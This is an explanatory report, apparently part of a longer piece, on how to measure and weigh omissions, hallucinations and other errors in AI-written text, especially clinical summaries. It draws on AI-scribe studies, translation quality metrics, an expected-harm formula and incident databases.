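Suppose Chatty's developers want to advertise that it never invents anything, so they program it to delete any statement it isn't sure of. This removes all nine inventions, but also 30 true statements about facts the doctor needed. Precision rises to 100%, recall falls from 99.9% to 96.9%, and the hallucination rate drops to zero. But the total number of errors more than triples, from 10 to 31.

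Real products show signs of the same trade-off between saying something false and leaving something out. Copilot gave the shortest answers in the news study and used the fewest direct quotations. Only eight of its 675 answers had significant problems with quotations, compared with 59 of Gemini's. But Copilot also had the most trouble with missing context, and the Swedish broadcaster SVT thought this was probably because its answers were so short.

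Chatbots that decline fewer questions can give more false information. The EBU and BBC cite tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. Chatbots in those tests declined to answer 31% of the time in August 2024 and never a year later. NewsGuard found that the rate of false information nearly doubled over that year, and attributed the increase partly to chatbots no longer declining to answer.

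Shorter notes aren't necessarily more accurate, though. The free scribe in the test by Anderson and colleagues wrote notes averaging 271 words, while the four commercial scribes averaged between 446 and 516. It left out 34.1% of the listed facts, about twice as many as the others. It also made the most errors of commission, so it may have been a worse product overall.

A better design can reduce both kinds of error. Asgari and colleagues recorded what happened when they changed their prompts and software, with 25 notes for each version:

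| Change | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| More detailed instructions on style and content, including an "unknown" option | Major ones fell from 4 to 1 | Major ones fell from 24 to 10 |
| Stricter writing rules for notes in a fixed data format | Total fell from 4 to 3 | Major ones fell from 61 to 0 |
| Extracting a list of facts before writing the note | Major ones rose from 4 to 25 | Major ones rose from 24 to 47 |

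Listing the facts first made everything worse here, perhaps because each extra step gave the model another chance to drop or distort something, although a similar step helped AI judges find omissions in finished notes. The team did see a trade-off in one comparison with its original prompt, where new style instructions reduced omissions but slightly increased hallucinations, most of them minor.

The successful instructions show how to avoid one version of the trade-off. They told GPT-4 always to record whether the patient had drug allergies. On its own, that rule could prevent omissions but introduce false statements, because a model that must fill in the line might write "none" when nobody had asked about allergies. Allowing "unknown" or "not mentioned" as an answer lets the model complete the note truthfully.

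Other research suggests that the trade-off is avoidable. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a study of stroke care, found that having several AI agents work on a case instead of a single model reduced average hallucination rates from 33.6% to 20.6% and omission rates from 38.5% to 24.5%. But a system with few omissions can still make other kinds of errors. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* describes a scribe that used video as well as sound to record simulated medication histories. It made 46 errors in 2,160 pieces of information, 36 of them errors of commission. In one case, it recorded a patient with a prawn allergy as having no known allergies.

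### Do the two kinds have different triggers?

A single error rate would do little harm if omissions and hallucinations always rose and fell together, because a high rate of one would indicate a high rate of the other. *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions* tested whether they do, using 2,075 mental health questions that GPT-4o wrote from combinations of topics, personal circumstances and moods. Llama 3.3, an open model, answered them. Human annotators found hallucinations in 6.5% of the answers and omissions in 13.2%.

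Hallucinations and omissions were most common on different topics. Hallucinations peaked at 10.9% for questions about medication. For questions about crisis and suicide, the hallucination rate was below average, at 4.3%, but the omission rate was 36.2%, the highest of any topic. A developer who looked only at hallucinations would have concluded that the model was safer than usual with suicidal users.

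Part of this difference comes from what the annotators expected. They counted an omission if an answer about self-harm lacked crisis resources, even when the user hadn't asked for any. Answers about health insurance had no equivalent requirement. The stricter standard is reasonable, since a person in danger needs that information, but it means the model could make more kinds of omissions when answering crisis questions.

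Compared with successful answers to similar questions, failures of both kinds tended to follow longer and more complex descriptions of the user's situation. Omissions were also linked to vague pronouns and more medical terms.

The evidence that emotional distress causes omissions in particular is weaker. GPT-4o compared failures with very similar successes and rated emotional distress as a bigger factor in omissions (2.46 out of 3) than in hallucinations (2.00). But only about a quarter of the omissions had a successful answer similar enough to compare. A separate matched analysis of the mood labels, such as "hopeless" and "anxious", found no significant differences. The study is therefore a good reason to measure the two errors separately for each topic, but its explanation of why they differ is tentative. It also tested only one model.

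### When is one rate enough?

A single error rate is easy to remember, and buyers can use it to compare products. An agreed total would also prevent companies from choosing which rate to publish. With separate rates, the makers of Terse could truthfully advertise its precision and the makers of Chatty its recall.

A single error rate is enough when only one kind of error matters for the decision. A librarian who wants to know how many links in a reading list work needs only the share of broken links. A high total error rate can also justify rejecting a product. The free scribe missed or garbled 46.1% of the listed facts, and few clinics would need a breakdown of those errors to reject it.

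A total also ranks two systems correctly if one of them is better on every kind of error. GPT-4 made fewer errors of all three kinds than GPT-3.5 in the emergency study by Williams and colleagues:

| Summaries with at least one | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 10% | 36% |
| Hallucination | 42% | 64% |
| Omission | 47% | 50% |
| Error of any kind | 67% | 90% |

GPT-4 does better on every type of error a hospital might most want to avoid, so the last row is a fair summary of the comparison. Copilot and ChatGPT had no clear order because each did better than the other on at least one measure. Someone has to check the separate rates at least once to find out whether a single rate is a fair summary.

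A hospital that tracks the same tool over time can use a total to detect problems if it keeps the same definitions and denominator. A sudden rise would show that something had gone wrong. A steady total is weaker evidence that nothing has gone wrong, because an update could turn Terse into Chatty without changing the total.

In *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, a review of generative AI in hospital administration, Wang and Wang (2026) suggest using different measures for different decisions. A hospital can compare a tool's average performance with its current way of working, but it should also have "stop rules" that suspend the tool after certain events, such as an uncorrected serious error, however good the average is. They also recommend setting the denominators for error rates before the tool goes into use. Nobody has yet tested whether their scheme makes patients safer.

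Two error rates are hardly more difficult to understand than one, which weakens the case for reporting a single rate for simplicity's sake. A label could show buyers that Terse left out 9 of 1,000 needed facts and invented 1 of its 992 statements, alongside the matching figures for Chatty.

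## How can error categories be tied to harms?

Separate error rates show how often a system makes each kind of error, but not how much harm those errors do. If Terse left out only visiting hours and Chatty invented only diagnoses, the hospital should clearly prefer Terse. To compare the systems, the hospital has to connect each kind of error to the harm it could cause a patient.

### From an error to a harm

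The missing penicillin allergy shows how to make that connection in six steps.

1. Fix the task and the reader. The text is a summary of a patient's note, and the reader is the patient's next doctor.
2. Label the kind of error. The summary leaves out the allergy, so this is an omission.
3. Name the decision that the error could change. The doctor might prescribe penicillin. If nobody can think of a decision that would change, the error probably won't harm anyone through this reader, and the assessment can stop here.
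4. Rate how severe the consequence would be if someone acted on the error. An allergic reaction to penicillin can be anything from a rash to a fatal collapse.
5. Estimate the chance that someone catches the error first. The doctor or the pharmacist may ask the patient about allergies.
6. Ask whether anyone could undo the result. A rash clears up, but a death is final.

For a given task and reader, the steps lead to a sum over the kinds of error:

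Expected harm = Σₖ *fₖ* × *uₖ* × *sₖ*

Here *fₖ* is the number of errors of kind *k* in, say, 1,000 texts, *uₖ* is the chance that such an error goes uncaught, and *sₖ* is its average severity. Reversibility has no term of its own, so raters have to include it in the severity. For example, Air Canada could pay Jake Moffatt back, but a voter who learns of a registration deadline the day after it passes can't vote in that election.

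Engineers use a similar method, Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, to list the ways each part of a system could fail and the effects of each failure. Many versions also score how likely inspectors are to miss the fault.

### A worked example

Suppose a hospital assesses 1,000 AI-written summaries. Severity runs from 0 (no consequence) to 100 (death), and all the numbers are invented.

| Kind of error | Errors per 1,000 summaries | Chance of going uncaught | Average severity | Expected harm |
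|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 100 | 0.8 | 2 | 160 |
| Unsupported claim | 40 | 0.5 | 4 | 80 |
| Contradiction | 20 | 0.5 | 20 | 200 |
| Self-contradiction | 10 | 0.2 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 170 | | | 460 |

Contradictions do more harm than omissions because many of them state the wrong dose. Omissions are five times as common, so a hospital that looked only at frequency would mistakenly address them first.

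Now suppose a pharmacist starts comparing every dose with the original record, and the chance that a contradiction goes uncaught falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The expected harm from contradictions drops from 200 to 40, and the total drops to 300. Omissions now account for more than half of the harm, although the generator's summaries have not changed.

The ranking changes when the chance of missing a contradiction falls below 0.4, so the hospital only needs to know whether the chance is above or below 0.4. Even that may be hard to establish, because the few studies of which errors clinicians catch are small and cover particular tasks.

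### A severity score for AI scribes

In *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025) had four doctors rate the severity of each error made by seven commercial scribes. Between August 2024 and January 2025, the team played the scribes recordings of eight consultations performed by actors. The doctors rated each error from 1 (not relevant) to 5 (fatal), and the team averaged their ratings. The table counts an error as severe if its average rating was 4 or more. The last two figures in the table's last column are calculated from the others.

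| Kind of error | Share of all errors | Proportion that were severe | Share of all severe errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 83.8% | 5.3% | 60% |
| Factual inaccuracy | 8.3% | 17.6% | about 20% |
| Hallucination | 7.8% | 18.8% | about 20% |

Hallucinations were about three and a half times as likely as omissions to be severe, but omissions were more than ten times as common. Asgari and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-4's notes.

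The team then combined the ratings into two versions of an Impact Score for each product. If *w* is an error's average rating, the linear version adds *w* for each error and the exponential version adds e*ʷ* − e. The choice of version can change which product looks safer, for example if one scribe makes ten "negligible" errors, each rated 2, and another makes a single fatal one.

| | Ten negligible errors | One fatal error |
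|---|---|---|
| Linear score | 20 | 5 |
| Exponential score | 46.7 | 146 |

The first scribe looks four times as bad under the linear score, while the second looks about three times as bad under the exponential score. The exponential score is closer to how most people would judge the two scribes, but it still counts a fatal error as equal to about 31 negligible ones, and many patients would put the number in the thousands. Draper and colleagues chose the curve because serious errors seemed disproportionately important, and they did not fit it to patient outcomes.

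The team averaged the ratings before applying the exponential, which can also hide one doctor's serious concern. If four doctors rate an error 5, 3, 2 and 2, one of them thinks it could kill someone, but the average is 3 and the error scores 17.4. Applying the exponential to each rating first and then averaging would give about 43.

Draper and colleagues note that a full risk assessment would also have to account for how likely an error is. It would need to include the chance that the error goes uncaught, because the makers of all seven scribes require a clinician to review each note before saving it. Scoring also takes a lot of work, since doctors have to rate every error by hand. The team suggests using the score for audits and safety reviews, not routinely.

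### Severity weights in translation

Translators have weighted errors in this way for longer. Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is a 2014 framework for judging human and machine translations. *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues, 2024) describes its current form. MQM lists addition, omission and mistranslation as separate accuracy errors, which correspond roughly to unsupported claims, omissions and contradictions. In MQM, accuracy means faithfulness to the original text, not factuality.

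An evaluator marks each error with a type and a severity, and each type of error then earns a penalty:

Penalty = number of errors × type weight × severity multiplier

*Preliminary Stage*, part of an MQM tutorial, gives every error type a default weight of 1. The default severity multipliers are 0 for a neutral error, 1 for a minor one, 5 for a major one and 25 for a severe one. A hospital that worried most about omissions could raise their weight to 2 or 3.

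Other organisations choose different multipliers. *Calculation of Quality Mark* (2024), from the European Parliament's Directorate-General for Translation, uses 50 for a minor error, 150 for a major error and 1,500 for a critical error, one that makes the text unfit for use. Suppose one translation has six major errors and another has one critical error.

| | Six major errors | One error of the worst kind |
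|---|---|---|
| MQM defaults | 30 | 25 |
| European Parliament | 900 | 1,500 |

The MQM defaults score the translation with the single disastrous error higher, while the Parliament's scheme scores the other one higher. Neither scheme is wrong in general. The Parliament publishes texts that people treat as official, so it has good reason to penalise unusable translations heavily.

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) has no term for the chance that a reader catches the error. This matters less in translation, because most people who read a translation can't read the original and will miss nearly every plausible error. A doctor with access to the patient's record can check a summary against it, so MQM's weights should include the missing term when they are used for medical summaries. The MQM Community Group at W3C, the main standards body for the web, aims to update the framework for generative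 AI.

### A jury of AI models

Researchers can also score harm directly, without using error categories. In *No-Harm-Jury*, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026) had the model Ministral-14B answer 3,000 medical questions from three collections. Five AI models, including Ministral-14B itself, then scored each answer from 0 to 1 on seven kinds of harm: informational, social, psychological, economic, epistemic, autonomy, and privacy. Psychological harm includes false reassurance, and economic harm includes unnecessary tests.

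For each kind of harm, the framework takes the median of the five scores, so one or two outlying scores have limited influence. It labels the answer "critical" if any of the seven medians reaches 0.4. The jury flagged 13.4% of non-empty answers to questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, 9.0% of those to questions from Indian medical entrance exams, and 2.9% of those to questions about research abstracts.

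The seven scores are useful because most severity scales for medical text measure only physical injury. An answer that sends a healthy person for an expensive scan harms them, but a scale from "not relevant" to "fatal" would rate that harm very low.

But no doctor checked the verdicts, and some are probably wrong. One question described a girl with a fever, a faint rash and an enlarged liver and spleen after a summer in Indonesia, and asked which organism was the most likely cause. Ministral-14B named the bacterium that causes typhoid. The jury called this critical, mainly because the answer didn't discuss other diagnoses. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa point out that these are textbook signs of typhoid, so the jury may have been wrong to flag the answer.

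The instructions may have produced other false alarms. They told the jurors that a score of up to 0.5 was acceptable, but the framework treats 0.4 as critical. The jurors also had very different standards. One, a model specialised for programming, gave informational harm only 0.40 times the jury's average score. The standard instructions left out seven of the framework's questions, including the one about outdated information and omissions, although jurors sometimes flagged omissions anyway, as in the typhoid case. The percentages are therefore better for deciding which answers a doctor should read first than for estimating how many are dangerous.

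### Tracing real incidents

Real incidents can show who gets hurt. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), Li, Bickersteth and colleagues recorded what went wrong, what harm followed and who suffered it in 499 publicly reported incidents involving AI-generated text, images, audio and video.

*Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li and Bickersteth's slides on the study, works through the example of Zachariah Crabill, a Colorado lawyer who filed a motion citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. The court denied the motion.

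| What the researchers recorded | Crabill's case |
|---|---|
| What went wrong | Hallucination and improper use |
| Harm | Damage to reputation, and to human rights and civil liberties |
| Who suffered it | Crabill and his client |

ChatGPT made the error, and Crabill failed to catch it. These failures correspond to the first two terms of the formula, and the harm occurred only because both happened. Li and colleagues conclude that preventing one failure in such a chain may be enough to prevent the harm.

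Hallucination played a part in 56 of the 499 incidents and was the most common failure among harms to users. Harms to everyone else came mostly from deliberate misuse, such as faked videos, and from undisclosed or unwelcome AI use. Unintended errors can also threaten people who aren't using the system, as when ChatGPT falsely accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement.

The map is a limited guide to severity because the researchers assumed the worst case when a report didn't reveal the outcome. For example, when a chatbot persuaded someone to have their dog put down, they treated the decision as wrong without knowing whether it was. They also stress that their data can show which failures and harms occur together, but not that one caused the other.

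### What "confabulation" covers

Organisations that manage AI risk often start from official definitions, which can leave out some kinds of error. Many companies voluntarily follow guidance from NIST, the US government's standards institute. The generative AI volume of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) lists "confabulation" as one of 12 risks.

NIST's definition covers false content that a system presents confidently, output that diverges from the prompt or other input, and statements that contradict the system's earlier statements in the same context. NIST also mentions invented citations and invented reasoning. Kim and colleagues use the term much more narrowly, only for errors that no rewording of the question can fix.

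In the running example, the definition clearly covers the summary with the tenfold dose and the one with two doses. It probably covers "is tolerating it well", because the remark diverges from the note even if it is true. NIST doesn't mention omissions. A summary without the allergy arguably diverges from the note, but a company that worked through the definition line by line could easily never test for missing facts. The definition also doesn't cover conflicts between separate answers, such as two neighbours being told different rules about voter ID, although it does cover whichever answer is false.

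NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. The formula for expected harm also uses likelihood and severity, but it splits likelihood into the chance that an error occurs and the chance that nobody catches it. NIST covers excessive trust in automated systems under a separate heading, so a company that assigns errors and excessive trust to different teams may never multiply the two probabilities.

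NIST also observes that any claim of harm assumes a baseline that the system makes worse. Doctors also forget to mention allergies, so a hospital that calculates the expected harm of AI-written summaries should do the same for the summaries its doctors write. Otherwise, it won't know whether the generator has made patients less safe.

### Matching each kind of error with a remedy

The table brings together typical harms from the cases in earlier sections and suggests a remedy for each kind of error.

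| Kind of error | Typical harm | Who bears it | Check that exposes it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Someone skips a necessary step or never sees a warning | The patient, voter or client whom the decision affects | Looking in the text for each item on a list of essential facts | Fixed lines for essential facts, with "not stated" as an option |
| Unsupported claim | The reader stops asking questions or believes something false about a person | The person whom the text describes | Searching the whole source for support | Deleting the claim or labelling it as background |
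| Invented source | A court penalises a lawyer, or a reader relies on evidence that doesn't exist | The user, the user's clients and later readers | Looking the source up | Automatic look-up, then a fresh search for evidence for the claim |
| Contradiction | A wrong dose, payment or date | Whoever takes the drug, pays the money or misses the date | Comparing each value with the matching line of the source | Software that copies important values directly from the source |
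| Self-contradiction | Delay, a wrong guess, or different treatment for people in the same position | Whoever gets the wrong version | Reading the whole text, or asking the question several times | A consistency check, then a return to the source to see which version is right |

The people harmed by an error often can't check the text themselves. A patient rarely sees the summary that the next doctor reads, and a client rarely looks up the cases in a lawyer's brief. Whoever uses the generator therefore has to check the text, even though that person may lose little if it is wrong.

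### Does context matter more than category?

The same kind of error can be trivial in one text and disastrous in another, so an error's category alone does not determine its harm. In translation, the MQM tutorial warns that an error that is critical in one project may be minor in the next, and it therefore rejects any universal scoring scheme. Transius, a centre for legal translation at the University of Geneva, notes in its marking scale that even a punctuation error can be critical in a sensitive passage.

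The figures for AI scribes also support the critic. Hallucinations were the errors most likely to be severe, but more than 80% of them were not, so anyone who ranked individual errors by category alone would often be wrong. The ranking of categories also varies between tasks, since omissions accounted for most of the severe errors in the medical advice that Wu and colleagues tested.

The method specifies the task and the reader before anyone labels an error, and it rates severity separately from the category. The category helps a hospital choose a check and a remedy, even when it gives little indication of how bad the error is. For example, a missing allergy and a missing appointment time differ enormously in severity, but a reviewer finds both by looking for facts that should be there, and a fixed line in the template can prevent both.

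### When raters disagree

Severity ratings are subjective, and experts disagree about them. Linguists disagree about where an error begins and ends, which type it belongs to and how severe it is. Lommel and colleagues attribute this to the nature of language rather than to incompetence. The physicians who graded answers for Wu and colleagues also disagreed with one another.

Larger samples and training help. Earlier work that Lommel and colleagues cite suggests that a translation score becomes reasonably stable only above about 200 sentences. If medical notes behave similarly and average 29 sentences, as in Asgari and colleagues' study, a hospital would need to pool at least seven notes before trusting a score. But a larger sample only evens out random disagreement. If one doctor always considers missing lifestyle advice serious and another never does, they will disagree however many notes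 they review.

A hospital can often make a decision without resolving the disagreement by repeating the calculation with the lowest and highest ratings and checking which conclusions stay the same. In the worked example, suppose the raters agree about omissions, but their estimates of average severity range from 12 to 30 for contradictions and from 2 to 6 for unsupported claims.

| Kind of error | Lowest expected harm | Highest expected harm |
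|---|---|---|
| Omission | 160 | 160 |
| Unsupported claim | 40 | 120 |
| Contradiction | 120 | 300 |

Because the raters disagree, it is unclear whether contradictions or omissions do more harm. But unsupported claims do less harm than omissions under every rating, so the hospital can safely address them later.

### Errors that fit two categories

The summary with two doses is both a self-contradiction and a contradiction, so a hospital that records it under both headings will count the same harm twice. Li and colleagues allowed several failures per incident, which is sensible for describing what happened, but their category counts can't be added together to get the number of incidents.

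The simplest solution is to put each error in only one category for the calculation, using a rule that the raters agree on in advance. For example, Thomson and Reiter's rule for basketball reports is to choose the label that needs the fewest corrections. The choice of rule doesn't affect the total. If the hospital in the worked example moved all ten self-contradictions into the row for contradictions without changing their severity or chance of going uncaught, that row would rise from 200 to 220 and the total would still be 460.

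The rule can affect the ranking when two kinds are close together. It can also hide that the right dose appeared alongside the wrong one, so raters should record the second label too, even though they leave it out of the sum.

### Rare disasters

Averages can hide the errors that matter most. The 100 omissions in the worked example have an average severity of only 2, but two of them, both missing allergies, could have a severity of 51 while the other 98 have a severity of 1. A score per word can also hide serious errors. Under MQM's uncalibrated formula, which subtracts the penalty points per word from 1, a 1,000-word translation whose only error is severe scores 97.5 out of 100.

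Multiplying averages can also give the wrong total if readers are not equally likely to miss serious and trivial errors. Suppose doctors catch 20 of the 100 omissions. The remaining harm is 80 if those 20 include both missing allergies and 180 if they include neither, but the formula gives 160 in both cases.

The best response is to divide the categories more finely and report the worst errors alongside the total. If missing allergies have their own row, the hospital can see how many there are and how many get through. The No-Harm-Jury framework flags an answer for its worst score instead of its average. Informational harm has a weight of only 0.25 in the framework's overall average, so an answer with the highest possible score for informational harm and no other harm would average 0.25. A cut-off of 0.4 on the average would never flag it. Flagging by the worst score does produce more false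 alarms, possibly including the typhoid answer, which averaged only 0.24.

Testing may miss the rarest disastrous errors. If a generator makes a fatal error in one summary out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 summaries has about a 90% chance of finding none. A hospital has to anticipate such errors and plant examples in test summaries to see whether its staff catch them.

### Errors that never make the news

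Collections of public incidents are an imperfect source for the numbers in the formula. They describe actual harm but, like Charlotin's database of court cases, miss the errors that nobody noticed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that sensational cases are probably overreported, and that people may conceal unauthorised use of AI at work.

Omissions are particularly likely to go unreported. An invented court case leaves evidence in a public document, and a judge may write about it. If a patient has an allergic reaction because a summary left out an allergy, the family and the hospital may see only an unlucky prescription. Omission is not among the 14 types of failure in the study by Li and colleagues, but when Draper and colleagues compared notes with transcripts, 83.8% of the errors they found were omissions. The two studies cover very different uses of AI, so some difference is expected, but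 one this large suggests that public reports miss a great deal.

Public incidents are good evidence of how an error leads to harm and who suffers. Estimates of how often errors occur should come from audits in which someone compares the text with its source, whether or not anyone has complained.

A hospital can also work backwards from the harm. It could search its records for patients who received penicillin despite a recorded allergy, then find the summary the doctor read and check whether it mentioned the allergy.
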